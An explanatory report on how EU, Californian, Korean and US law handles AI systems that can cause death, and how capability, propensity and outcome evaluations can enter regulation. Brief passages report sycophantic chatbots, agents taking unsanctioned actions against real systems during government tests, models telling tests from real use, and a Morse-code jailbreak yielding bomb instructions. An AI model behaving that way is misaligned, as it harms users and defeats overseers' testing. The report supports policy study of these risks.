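# AI systems that can cause death: how laws treat them and what safety tests can contribute

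## What counts as lethal harm, and how law can use tests

"Lethal harm" means death or life-threatening injury that an artificial intelligence (AI) system contributes to by acting, by failing or by helping a person cause it. These cases have little in common, and lawmakers have mostly dealt with them separately, through product safety law, consumer protection, the law of war and, more recently, statutes written for AI. Governments trying to prevent lethal harm now often use structured safety tests, which researchers call evaluations. But a test result has no legal effect until a statute, a regulator or a court attaches a consequence to it.

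### Four routes to a death

The most familiar way for AI to cause death is through a product failure, as when a driverless car misjudges a pedestrian's path or a program that reads brain scans misses a bleed. Courts and regulators have long dealt with dangerous products, and AI mostly adds new ways for them to fail. The EU's AI Act of 2024 defines a "safety component" as a part that performs a safety function or whose failure endangers people or property (the European Commission's *Article 3* page reproduces the definition). The term can therefore cover a part that nobody designed with safety in mind.

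Conversations with a chatbot can also end in a death, as when someone in crisis talks to one for weeks and then dies by suicide or attacks another person. This can happen without any software malfunction. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines sycophancy as the tendency of AI systems to flatter or validate users even when that means giving harmful information. A chatbot with this tendency may be dangerous for a few users even if most find it pleasant. Because the harm involves a human decision, its cause is harder to prove than a brake failure. California already has protections against self-harm, which the California Governor's Office (2026) mentions alongside the state's rules on child safety and deepfakes.

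Weapons are meant to kill, so an autonomous weapon that identifies the right target and kills it has worked as intended and would pass a reliability test. The legal questions are whom it may kill and how much of the decision a human must make. Studies of civilian AI rules usually leave weapons out. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), for instance, acknowledges the risks of military AI but does not cover it.

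General-purpose models, which can write text and code for almost any task, might help someone build a biological weapon, or might themselves take harmful actions outside their developer's control. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of their time), lists both dangers in its findings (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

The evidence for this last route consists largely of test results. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies released models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. On loss of control, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, disclosed in July 2026 that AI agents had taken unsanctioned action against real systems and people during tests. *Mapping General-Purpose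 AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) reports that the institute counted nineteen such events in ten evaluation runs.

Some laws count only some of these deaths. Under the AI Act, one death or serious harm to one person's health is enough for a "serious incident", and the AI system may have led to it "directly or indirectly", so a chatbot conversation could qualify. SB 53 mainly concerns "catastrophic risk", which for deaths and injuries means more than 50 victims in one incident, so a single suicide doesn't qualify. But an analysis by the California Assembly lists loss of control that causes death or bodily injury as a separate reportable event, for which one victim is enough.

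### Hazard, probability and severity

Law and engineering distinguish three things that people loosely call "risk". A hazard is a source of possible harm, probability is the chance that the hazard causes harm, and severity is how bad the harm would be. The EU's product safety regulation, quoted in the European Union Agency for Railways' *Risk* entry, defines risk as the combination of the probability that a hazard causes harm and the severity of that harm. The OECD, an intergovernmental body that has drafted definitions of AI incidents, gives the example of a chemical plant in *Name it to tame it*. An explosion there is a graver risk if the plant is in a densely populated area. Moving the plant to a desert would lower the severity without changing the hazard.

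Expected deaths are the probability of an event multiplied by the number of people it would kill. Suppose a medical device has a one-in-a-million chance of killing a patient each time a doctor uses it, and doctors use it ten million times a year. It would kill about ten people a year. Now suppose a general-purpose model has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of enabling an attack that kills 10,000 people. That is also ten expected deaths a year.

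The two cases still need different law. The device's victims die one at a time, and a regulator can count them, find the fault and order a repair. The model will probably have no recorded deaths for years, and when there are deaths to investigate, there will already be thousands. The World Internet Conference makes the same practical distinction. It puts prompt response and containment first for frequent, fast-spreading harms, and calls for tests before release, with thresholds set in advance, for harms that are widespread and hard to reverse.

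### The legal tools, in order of time

Bans are the earliest legal control, and a legislature can ban either a use of AI or a capability, so that nobody may release a model able to do a certain thing. Schwab and colleagues found 127 prohibitions relevant to general-purpose AI in the twenty jurisdictions they studied, which included the EU but not the United States or China. Ninety addressed a use, only 24 addressed a capability, and the rest addressed outcomes. The distinction matters for testing because a laboratory can check a model's capabilities before release, whereas a forbidden use can be detected only after someone has committed it.

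Classification comes next, and sorts systems into groups with different duties. The German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, in *Risk levels*, sums up the EU approach as stricter rules for higher risk. A spam filter faces few or none, while systems in the Act's high-risk class carry heavy duties. For general-purpose models, lawmakers often use a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which a law applies. Computation is only a stand-in for danger, but it is easier to measure. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, call thresholds imperfect but necessary, and advise governments to keep the power to change the metric as well as the number.

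Some systems need approval before sale. In the EU, the provider, or in some cases an outside body, shows through a conformity assessment that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements. Rules that require published safety plans are less strict. A developer can release its model without permission but must publish how it assesses and manages the dangers. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* describes SB 53 this way, as putting transparency first to build up evidence for later regulation. The law backs the plans with a civil penalty that the state's Attorney General can enforce (California Governor's Office, 2025).

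After release, developers covered by SB 53 must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Schwab and colleagues divide a reporting duty into four parts: someone to report to, an event that triggers the report, a deadline, and a consequence for not reporting. The duty is unenforceable if any part is missing. Many existing provisions lack at least one, often because they use words like "promptly" instead of setting a deadline.

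Under liability law, an injured person or a bereaved family sues after the harm, and a court decides whether the company took reasonable care or sold a defective product. Courts can do this without an AI statute, and can deal with harms that no legislator foresaw. But lawsuits are slow, and the prospect of damages deters only companies that expect to still be in business when the damages are due.

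An order to stop can come at any point after release. The AI Act defines a recall, which brings a system back or disables it, and a withdrawal, which keeps it from reaching the market. Emergency shutdown is more drastic. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) points out that refineries and chemical plants already have systems that halt a process when conditions become hazardous. For AI, according to the Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, California and members of Congress had put forward three proposals by late November 2026, none of which had become law.

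### Three kinds of evaluation

A capability evaluation measures what a system can do. For example, researchers give two groups of novices the same difficult laboratory task, one group with an AI model and the other with ordinary internet access. The difference in their success is the model's uplift. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) argues for such trials because a model may well produce alarming text without making anyone more dangerous than a search engine would. These trials are demanding, so developers often use proxy tasks, such as sets of expert questions. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) explains how the scores relate to a capability threshold, the level of ability that would make severe harm possible. Since nobody can run the tests constantly, developers choose a score some distance below the threshold as the trigger for action, so they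 have time to respond before a model reaches it.

Behaviour is different from ability. A chatbot may be able to direct a suicidal person to a crisis line and still fail to do it. To test behaviour, evaluators might play a user who mentions suicide late in a long conversation, repeat this several hundred times, and count how often the chatbot responds safely. Researchers call this a propensity evaluation. *Safe for Whom?* (2025) objects that capability and propensity tests usually cover isolated prompts and replies, without accounting for who is using the system and why.

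Evaluators can also measure outcomes in use. For example, they can count injury crashes per million miles of driverless travel and compare that rate with the rate for human drivers on the same roads. This comes closest to measuring the harm that safety laws are meant to prevent. More generally, deVadoss (2026) argues in *Conformance as a Distribution* that legal conformance should mean a rate of failure in a stated use rather than a benchmark score, which describes a model.

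Rates of death are hard to establish, however, because deaths are rare. If a system completes *n* independent trials without a failure, the highest failure rate consistent with that record, at 95% confidence, is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n*. Showing a rate below one in a thousand therefore takes about 3,000 trials without a failure, and showing a rate below one in a million takes about three million. Random sampling requires even more trials when the people most in danger are a small share of users. If one user in a hundred is in crisis, an evaluator who samples at random needs a hundred times as many users to learn the same amount about those in crisis.

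The three kinds of evaluation help to assess different parts of risk. According to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), capability tests help to assess the hazard, and propensity tests the likelihood that it causes harm. Outcome data can show both the probability and the severity of harm, but only after the system has been deployed, so they cannot be the first line of defence against a mass-casualty attack.

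A test that finds a danger is also better evidence than one that finds none. A model that gives working help with a weapon has the ability, but if it gives none, the testers may have asked in the wrong way. The Singapore Consensus cites a system that gave bomb-making instructions to anyone who asked in Morse code, which researchers discovered only after its release. Bengio and colleagues add that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a model that behaves well in tests may not behave well in real use.

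### Five places where a test can enter the law

The law can use an evaluation to classify a system. The AI Act's definition of "systemic risk" refers to models whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and a capability test is the direct way to identify them. In practice, legislators have preferred to classify models by compute. None of the 127 prohibitions that Schwab and colleagues collected takes effect at a stated level of capability.

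A law can make passing a test a condition of release, but only if someone has defined what counts as a pass. Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to evaluate them with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, but *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) finds little guidance in the Act on what such an evaluation should contain. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, report the same gap in the risk assessments that the EU and California call for. If a law requires only that a developer run a test, the developer complies by running it, even if the result is alarming.

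In a lawsuit, a company can use a record of thorough testing as evidence of reasonable care. But if the record shows that the company found a danger and released the product anyway, it is strong evidence for the plaintiff. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise a company not to test, which is one reason to make testing compulsory. The tests also have to fit the use in question. In a medical example from *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026), evidence that a system drafts good messages for a clinician to review does not establish that it can safely advise patients alone. Test records also become outdated as developers change the model and its tools. deVadoss would give each record an expiry date and make that date part of the standard of care.

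A test result can trigger a report before anyone is hurt. The OECD distinguishes AI incidents, which have caused harm, from AI hazards, which plausibly could, and most reporting duties start only with an incident. California's SB 53 goes further by requiring large developers to send the state's emergency services office, every three months, their assessments of catastrophic risk from models in internal use, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63*.

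Finally, a test result can be grounds for ordering that an AI system be shut down. A test would have the most force in this role, but the law here is also the least settled. Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, finds it unclear who would give the order, what exactly would be shut down, and when that would be justified.

### Questions to put to any such law

The first question is which harms a law covers, because a law aimed at mass casualties may do nothing for the family of one person who is killed. The second is what triggers a legal duty. A duty may begin with a type of use, an amount of computation, a test result or a death, and the later it begins, the less it can prevent.

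It also matters who does the testing. Companies know their own products best, but they have the most to lose from a bad result. Of the 136 provisions on evaluation that Schwab and colleagues found, 90 allow or require self-assessment, usually by the company that built or deployed the system.

Failing a safety test often has no consequences. Eleven of the twenty jurisdictions have a public body that evaluates AI, but only one of those bodies, the EU's AI Office, has the power to act on what it finds. The UK's AI Security Institute runs some of the most thorough tests of any government, on models that companies choose to submit. If it finds that a model is dangerous, it can publish the finding but cannot make the company change the model.

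## The EU AI Act: which uses are classed as high-risk

The EU's AI Act classifies AI systems mainly by the use their makers intend. A developer checks, in order, whether the Act bans the practice, whether the system is part of a product that EU safety law already regulates, whether it serves a listed use, and, if it does, whether an exemption applies. None of these steps requires measuring what the system can do or how often it fails. AI made only for military use falls outside the Act, and general-purpose models have separate rules.

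Under the Act, a "provider" is a company that develops a system, or has one developed, and sells it under its own name. The provider must decide whether the system is high-risk before putting it on sale. Its main guide is the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May. The legal deadline was 2 February, according to datalawgy's *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*. There appears to be no final version yet. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* reports that the consultation ran until 23 July and that the Commission plans to adopt the final text by the end of the year. The final guidelines will not be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act.

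### Prohibited practices

Article 5 bans nine practices, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* page. They include social scoring, emotion recognition at work and the untargeted collection of face images. Most of the bans protect privacy and equal treatment, and none depends on whether a system could kill.

Two of the Act's bans could still apply to an AI system that causes a death. The first covers harmful manipulation, and the second covers exploiting vulnerabilities such as those due to age or disability. Both require the system to materially distort someone's behaviour in a way that causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. The first also requires manipulative, deceptive or subliminal techniques. A chatbot that wore down a depressed teenager's resistance to suicide might meet these conditions, but one that only gave careless replies probably would not.

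### The product route

An AI system that is not banned is high-risk under Article 6(1) if it meets two conditions. First, it must be a product covered by the laws in Annex I, or a safety component of one. Annex I lists EU laws on machinery, toys, lifts, medical devices, cars, aircraft and other goods. Second, the product must need a third-party conformity assessment under those laws, in which an outside body checks it before sale. Some of the laws let a manufacturer check its own product if it follows harmonised standards, but the European Commission holds that using this option does not change the AI system's classification.

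There are two ways to be a safety component, and either is enough.

| Criterion | Question | Main evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safety function | Does the provider intend the component to prevent or reduce risks to people or property? | Instructions, technical documents, sales materials |
| Dangerous failure | Would its failure or malfunction endanger people or property? | System design, analysis of how it can fail and what would follow |

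The second criterion includes components that were not sold as safety equipment. The Commission gives the example of a lift program that times the doors and detects obstacles. Its maker may only want to make the lift efficient, but a malfunction could injure a passenger. Failures include missed detections, late outputs and performance that drifts over time. Discomfort and purely financial loss do not count as danger. The Commission also says the failure should be more than "a theoretical possibility", but it does not specify how probable it must be.

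### The listed uses and the exemption

The other route to high-risk status is Annex III, which lists uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. Most entries, such as software that marks exams or scores loan applicants, concern fair treatment. The entries closest to lethal harm cover systems that prioritise emergency calls, as well as safety components in road traffic, digital infrastructure and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. The list is exhaustive, and adding a human reviewer does not remove a system from it.

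In its draft, the European Commission interprets "safety component" more narrowly for infrastructure than for products. It counts a system only if the system performs a safety function that directly protects the infrastructure's physical integrity, and it tells providers to consider whether a backup would prevent the harm. It almost entirely drops the criterion that a system's failure would be dangerous. That is hard to reconcile with the amended Act, under which any AI system whose failure "would endanger health and safety" qualifies as a safety component. The draft came out before that amendment was final, so the Commission has a reason to revise this part.

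A system on the Annex III list can still escape high-risk status under Article 6(3) if it does one of four things:

- performs a narrow procedural task, such as converting documents into another format
- improves the result of work that a person has already completed
- detects patterns in past decisions, without replacing or influencing them unless a person properly reviews the case
- prepares material for a later assessment

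For example, software that transcribes emergency calls might qualify for the exemption, but software that scores callers by urgency would not. The exemption never covers systems that profile people or systems classed as high-risk through the product route.

The provider decides whether its system qualifies, records its reasons and registers the system in an EU database. Nobody separately assesses how dangerous the system is. The Commission accepts that a system can meet one of the four conditions even though "certain risks might remain". National authorities can later review the decision and fine a provider that misclassified its system to avoid the rules.

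### Three systems classified

An industrial robot's collision detector might use cameras to spot a person in the working area and then slow or stop the arm. It is a safety component because its purpose is to prevent injury, and the European Commission gives nearly the same example. It is high-risk if EU machinery law also requires an outside assessment, as it does for certain safety components that use machine learning. But the AI Act's detailed duties will not apply to it directly. The European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved machinery to a part of Annex I where other laws supply the requirements. The Commission must now add matching requirements to the machinery regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028.

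According to the European Commission, a traffic-control system that monitors roads and adjusts traffic lights is high-risk under Annex III only if a member state has formally identified the road authority or operator using it as a "critical entity" under a separate directive. The same software could therefore be high-risk in one city but not in another with equally dangerous junctions. Suppliers may not know which operators are critical entities, since operators need not disclose their status. The Commission says suppliers can choose to meet the high-risk rules anyway, and critical operators can require this in their contracts. A program that only analyses traffic flow, and does not itself change the lights, is outside the high-risk category whoever uses it.

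A home heating optimiser that learns when people are home and adjusts the temperature to save energy is not high-risk. It has no safety function, and the Commission expects a failure to cause discomfort or a higher bill. If the software controls combustion in a gas boiler and a fault could produce carbon monoxide, it is a safety component even though its purpose is still efficiency. It is then high-risk if the boiler also needs an outside assessment. The Commission says a thermostat might also qualify in some homes, depending on its design and on whether children or vulnerable people use it.

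### What high-risk status requires

High-risk systems remain legal, but their providers take on a set of duties:

- **Risk management (Article 9).** Identify and reduce risks throughout the system's life, including those from foreseeable misuse, and test the system before sale.
- **Data (Article 10).** Use suitable data for training and testing, and check it for bias.
- **Records (Articles 11 and 12).** Keep technical documentation and make the system log events automatically.
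- **Instructions and oversight (Articles 13 and 14).** Tell users what the system can and cannot do, and make it possible for a person to intervene or stop it.
- **Performance (Article 15).** Achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

Providers must also run a quality management system and monitor their products after sale. Breaches of these duties can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

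Before a product is sold, a notified body, which is a testing organisation designated by a national government, usually checks that it complies. Providers of Annex III systems outside biometrics assess their own compliance. The maker of a traffic-light controller therefore certifies its own work, even though that category exists because failures could endanger lives on a large scale. After sale, national market surveillance authorities can investigate, demand corrections and order a withdrawal. The EU's AI Office does this for many systems whose provider also built the underlying general-purpose model.

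Article 9 requires tests against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" set in advance. The thresholds are similar to a pass mark, but the provider chooses them. The Act doesn't specify, for example, whether a robot's detector may miss one in every 10,000 people who enter its working area, or how many trials would establish that rate. The statistics of rare failures suggest that it would take about 30,000 trials without a miss to show that the true rate is lower.

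### Standards that turn duties into tests

Harmonised standards are supposed to fill this gap. A standard for detectors could specify the lighting, clothing and walking speeds to test, the number of trials, and how to calculate and report the miss rate. An inspector could then repeat the test and compare the results. Companies do not have to follow harmonised standards, but those that do are legally presumed to comply with the duties the standards cover.

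The standards are more than a year late. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, records that the Commission requested them in May 2023 from CEN and CENELEC, the European standards bodies. The bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published one standard in October 2026, and the rest were still in development. The published standard covers quality management, meaning how a company organises its work, and does not specify how many pedestrians a system may fail to detect.

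The delay also limits how manufacturers can get their products approved. Some product laws let a manufacturer avoid an outside assessment by following harmonised standards. Under the Digital Omnibus, the manufacturer of a high-risk AI product can do this only if harmonised standards, or substitute specifications from the Commission, also cover all of the AI Act's requirements. Until those exist, a notified body has to assess the product.

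### Reporting a death

The Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to any of these outcomes:

- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU legal obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

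Under Article 73, the provider of a high-risk system must report a serious incident to the authority in the country where it happened. The provider generally has 15 days from when it becomes aware of the incident, but only two days for serious disruption of infrastructure. For a death, it must report as soon as it establishes or suspects that the system was a cause, and within 10 days. The first report can be incomplete, so a provider can't delay it until a full investigation is finished. The provider must then investigate, and must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later findings about the cause.

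This duty has all four parts of a workable reporting rule, but it applies only to high-risk systems. If a chatbot conversation contributes to a suicide, the chatbot's provider may not have to report it under Article 73. The duty also has little practical effect yet, because the rules that make a system high-risk have not started to apply.

### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The Digital Omnibus, which took effect on 27 July 2026, delayed the rules for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. It also delayed the rules for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. According to the amendment, the standards were late and national authorities were not ready, so companies would have faced duties without knowing how to meet them. This is a fair reason for a delay, but it means that delays in writing the standards effectively determined when the law would apply.

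If a provider has lawfully sold at least one unit of a system before the relevant date, it can keep selling that type of system without meeting the new requirements unless the design changes significantly. This spares companies from recertifying old products, but it also gives the maker of a mediocre detector a reason not to improve it. According to the European Commission, systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design has not changed. This should include many traffic-control systems.

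The amendment also rewrote the definition of a safety component. A safety function now has to be the component's intended purpose, and systems used solely for things like convenience or performance optimisation do not qualify. This may greatly reduce the law's scope for some products. The reduction should be smaller for systems that can cause death, because the next paragraph of the law restores any system whose failure would endanger health and safety, including the gas boiler's software.

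Two further changes deal with overlap between laws. One is the transfer of machinery, which affects the robot's detector. The other requires the Commission to specify, by August 2027, where existing product laws already protect people as well as the AI Act does, so that it can limit duplicate duties. The Omnibus also added a ban on AI that generates child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. This ban, the ninth by the Commission's count, began to apply on 2 December 2026.

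### What intended purpose misses

A provider defines a system's intended purpose through its instructions, advertising and technical documents. If a company presents a general-purpose system as broadly useful and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the European Commission will treat those uses as intended. Excluding them in the terms of service is not enough if the marketing suggests otherwise. A customer who puts an ordinary system to a high-risk use takes on the provider's duties.

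These rules help only when the dangerous use is on the list. Annex III does not list talking to a suicidal person or helping someone plan an attack, so a companion chatbot can stay outside the high-risk category however many of its users come to harm, unless it falls under another entry. Article 9 requires providers to consider foreseeable misuse, but only for systems already classed as high-risk, and that classification depends on the system's intended purpose, which by definition excludes misuse. Families may still have a claim under the EU's new product liability directive, which does not depend on the AI Act's categories.

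The new ban on sexual images shows that EU lawmakers can write a rule based on what a system does. An image generator can break the Digital Omnibus even if its provider never intended it to make such images. It does so if the images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible" result, without significant technical modification, and the provider has not taken reasonable and adequate safety measures. An evaluator can test for this by giving the system a fixed set of requests, including common attempts to get around its safeguards, and counting how often it produces a prohibited image. The same kind of rule could conceivably cover chatbots that encourage suicide, but it would be harder to write because a harmful conversation is harder to recognise than a prohibited image.

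### Predictable categories or measured danger

Still, there are good reasons to classify systems by category. A company needs to know its duties while it is designing a product, when there is no accident record and perhaps no working system to test. Categories are also harder to manipulate than test results. If a good score took a system out of the high-risk class, the provider would have a strong incentive to choose an easy test, and the authorities would have to check that test before deciding which rules applied. With a fixed list, an inspector can often begin by checking how the provider's sales material describes the system's use.

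One objection to these categories is that they do not match danger very well. Exam-marking software is high-risk, but a traffic-light controller is not if the city has no operator legally classed as critical. A high-risk detector that misses one person in a hundred also has the same classification as one that misses one in a million. Part of this mismatch is deliberate, because the Act also protects fundamental rights, and a wrongly marked exam can do real damage without killing anyone. The traffic example is harder to defend, because an operator's legal status is some indication of how many people depend on a service, but very little indication of whether a faulty signal will cause a fatal crash.

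The categories seem a reasonable way to decide who must test, but with most of the standards missing, they risk becoming a poor substitute for the tests. Regulators can still act on evidence of danger later. Article 82 lets an authority act against a high-risk system that endangers people even though it meets every requirement. The Commission also reviews Annex III every year and can add uses, taking into account harm that has already occurred. But adding a use takes time and covers a whole type of use, and there is no quick way to classify an unlisted system as high-risk because of a bad test result.

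South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, classes AI in areas such as energy, drinking water, healthcare and transport as "high-impact", but only where the system may significantly affect or endanger life, physical safety or basic rights. A company must judge in advance whether its system qualifies, and can ask the science ministry to confirm. The ministry can then consider how a particular product works, but companies get less certainty from the text of the law alone. The penalties are much lighter than under the EU Act, with a maximum fine of 30 million won (roughly $20,000), and the government has promised a grace period of at least a year before it imposes any.

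## Medical AI in the United States: approval before sale

In the United States, a company usually has to send test results to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before selling an AI medical device. If the results do not satisfy the agency, the company cannot sell the device. The FDA reviews the evidence itself, whereas the EU leaves conformity assessments to outside bodies or the manufacturers.

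Like the EU's AI Act, the US system starts from intended use. A product is a medical device if, among other things, its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease.

### How the danger of death affects a device's class

The FDA's *Overview of Medical Device Classification and Reclassification* explains that the agency sorts devices into three classes according to their risks and the controls that would make them reasonably safe and effective. Class I devices pose the least risk and mostly need only general controls, such as registration, accurate labelling and good manufacturing practice. Class II devices also need special controls, which are requirements for one type of device and can include performance tests. Class III devices pose the most risk and need full premarket approval.

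The legal definition of Class III, reproduced on the website CustomsMobile, has two parts. The device must support or sustain life, be substantially important in preventing damage to health, or present a potential unreasonable risk of illness or injury. There must also be too little information to conclude that general and special controls would be enough. A device whose failure could kill can therefore be in Class II if the FDA thinks it knows how to control the danger.

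Software that alerts doctors to strokes is in Class II for this reason, although a missed stroke can be fatal. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found that all 168 of the machine-learning devices it counted for 2024 were in Class II.

### Three routes to market

Most AI devices reach the market through the 510(k) route, in which the maker shows that its product is "substantially equivalent" to a predicate, a device already legally on sale. The two must have the same intended use, and any technical differences must not raise different questions of safety or effectiveness. The De Novo route is for devices with low to moderate risk and no predicate, and premarket approval is for high-risk devices.

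Alshahrani (2026), in *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, counted 1,614 authorisations on the FDA's list of AI devices up to June 2026. These cover about 1,195 separate devices, because some authorisations are for new versions of the same product. The review times below come from *FDA-Regulated AI-Enabled Medical Devices With Pediatric Indications*, which covers AI devices up to 2024.

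| Route | What the maker must show | AI authorisations | Median review time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 510(k) | Substantial equivalence to a device already on sale | 1,553 (96.2%) | 134 days |
| De Novo | That general or special controls make a new type of device reasonably safe and effective | 40 (2.5%) | 264 days |
| Premarket approval | That the device itself is safe and effective | 21 (1.3%) | 349 days |

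A De Novo decision can shape the evidence for many later products. In 2018 the FDA authorised Viz.AI Contact, which checks brain scans for blocked arteries and alerts a specialist. According to the FDA, the company compared the software with two neuroradiologists on 300 stored images and submitted evidence that it could alert a specialist sooner than usual. The decision created a new device category, and Alshahrani found that 85 later products or versions had entered it through the 510(k) route.

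The main weakness of the 510(k) route is that equivalence to an older device does not show that patients do better. *FDA Approval of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Devices in Radiology* examined the documents for 717 radiology devices. Only 33 had been tested prospectively, on new cases as they arose, and only 56 had been tested with a person using the software. A test that measures how many blockages the software finds on stored scans can't show whether a busy hospital will treat more patients in time.

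### Approving software changes in advance

AI developers often retrain their software, and a change that could significantly affect safety normally needs a new application. They can avoid this with a predetermined change control plan. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024, reissued August 2025) sets out the plan's three parts: the changes the developer plans, the method and pass marks for testing each one, and an assessment of the benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan with the device, the developer can later make those changes without a new application, as long as the device's intended use stays the same.

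The FDA (2026) cleared a plan of this kind in July 2026 for Rapid Vessel Occlusion (Rapid VO), another stroke detector. The maker tested the software on scans from 33 hospitals and other clinical sites, and three neuroradiologists decided by majority which scans showed a blockage. Rapid VO found 95.6% of the blockages (108 of 113) and correctly did not flag 90.5% of the scans without one. These figures leave out 32 scans of severely narrowed arteries. When the maker counted those as cases the software should flag, the detection rate fell to 86.9%.

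The plan permits four kinds of change:

- adjusting the software to accept differently formatted scans, without retraining
- retraining it for new CT scanners
- retraining it on more data if its accuracy drifts by more than 10%
- making it faster without changing its results

Suppose the maker retrains the detector for a new brand of scanner. The maker must test the new version on the original cases, on new cases and on both together. The lower end of the 95% confidence interval must be at least 80% both for the share of blockages detected and for the share of scans without blockages correctly cleared. The new version must not perform worse than the old one by more than an FDA-approved margin for any sex, age group, scanner brand, slice thickness or blocked artery. If it passes, the maker can release it with a new label that describes the change and gives the current accuracy figures.

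The overall pass mark is fairly lenient. On a test set with 113 blockages, the retrained software could miss 14 and still meet it, although the original missed only five. The subgroup checks are therefore the main protection against a worse version, but the public summary does not give their margins. Some of the original subgroups were also very small. The test included only 19 blockages of the basilar artery, which supplies the brainstem. These blockages are often fatal. The software found 16 of the 19, so its true detection rate for this type could plausibly be anywhere from 62% to 95%.

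Even so, a test result has a definite legal effect here, which is rare. The maker proposes the thresholds and the FDA must accept them before sale, whereas under the EU's AI Act the provider sets its own. The maker cannot release a retrained version under the plan if it fails the tests. If the maker releases it anyway, without a new clearance that the change requires, the device is legally "adulterated and misbranded", and the FDA can have it seized or ask a court to stop its sale.

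### Deaths, malfunctions and recalls after sale

Federal rules generally give manufacturers 30 days to report to the FDA after they learn that a device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. They must also report malfunctions that would be likely to do so if they happened again. This low threshold alerts the FDA to possible dangers early, but it also means that a report does not establish that the device caused harm.

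The TruDi Navigation System shows surgeons where their instruments are during sinus operations. Tuoi Tre News' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026), a reprint of a Reuters investigation, compares reports about TruDi from before and after the company Acclarent announced in 2021 that the system would use machine learning. TruDi had been on the market for about three years by then, and the FDA had received reports of seven malfunctions and one injury. Afterwards the FDA received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events, and at least ten people had been injured by November 2025. In most of the injuries, TruDi allegedly gave surgeons the wrong position for their instruments.

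Two patients who had strokes after damage to a carotid artery have sued in Texas. One suit alleges that Acclarent aimed for only 80% accuracy in some of the new technology. Acclarent denies the allegations in both suits, and its owner, Integra LifeSciences, says there is no credible evidence that TruDi or its AI caused any injury.

The reports are a good reason to investigate, but they can't show that the AI caused the injuries. They are unconfirmed, often lack detail, and sometimes describe the same event more than once. They also don't include the number of operations performed. If surgeons used TruDi ten times as often after 2021, ten times as many reports could occur without any change in the injury rate. The two operations in the lawsuits had the same surgeon as well as the same software. A proper investigation would compare injury rates with and without the AI features in similar operations,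 and check the system's logs against the instruments' true positions.

Reports about AI devices in general have the same limits. Reuters found at least 1,401 reports about devices on the FDA's AI list between 2021 and October 2025, but only about 115 mentioned software, algorithms or programming. Alshahrani cites an analysis of 943 reports, which found that many events reflected user error and that important context was missing. A hospital may not know that the AI was at fault, so a low number of reported AI faults is weak evidence of safety.

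Recalls are stronger evidence that something is wrong with a product, though many require only a software fix. The Reuters investigation cites research that linked 60 AI devices to 182 recalls. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, roughly twice the rate for all devices that the FDA authorised under similar rules. This suggests that testing before sale misses problems that soon appear in use, but recall counts do not measure how many patients those problems harmed.

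### Chatbots for health and therapy

As of September 2026, the FDA had not authorised any device that uses generative AI, according to the trade publication MedTech Dive. General commercial chatbots are outside its oversight because the law goes mainly by intended use, so they can give medical advice to millions of people without any FDA review. Many people use them for health advice, and one study found that nearly a quarter of people who use large language models had used one for mental health.

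A company that sells a chatbot as a treatment is in a different position. One such company, Limbic, offers cognitive behavioural therapy through phone calls with an AI voice agent. It is taking part in an FDA pilot that exempts companies from premarket authorisation while they collect data from real use. Because the FDA is gathering evidence on these products after people start using them, careful monitoring is much more important.

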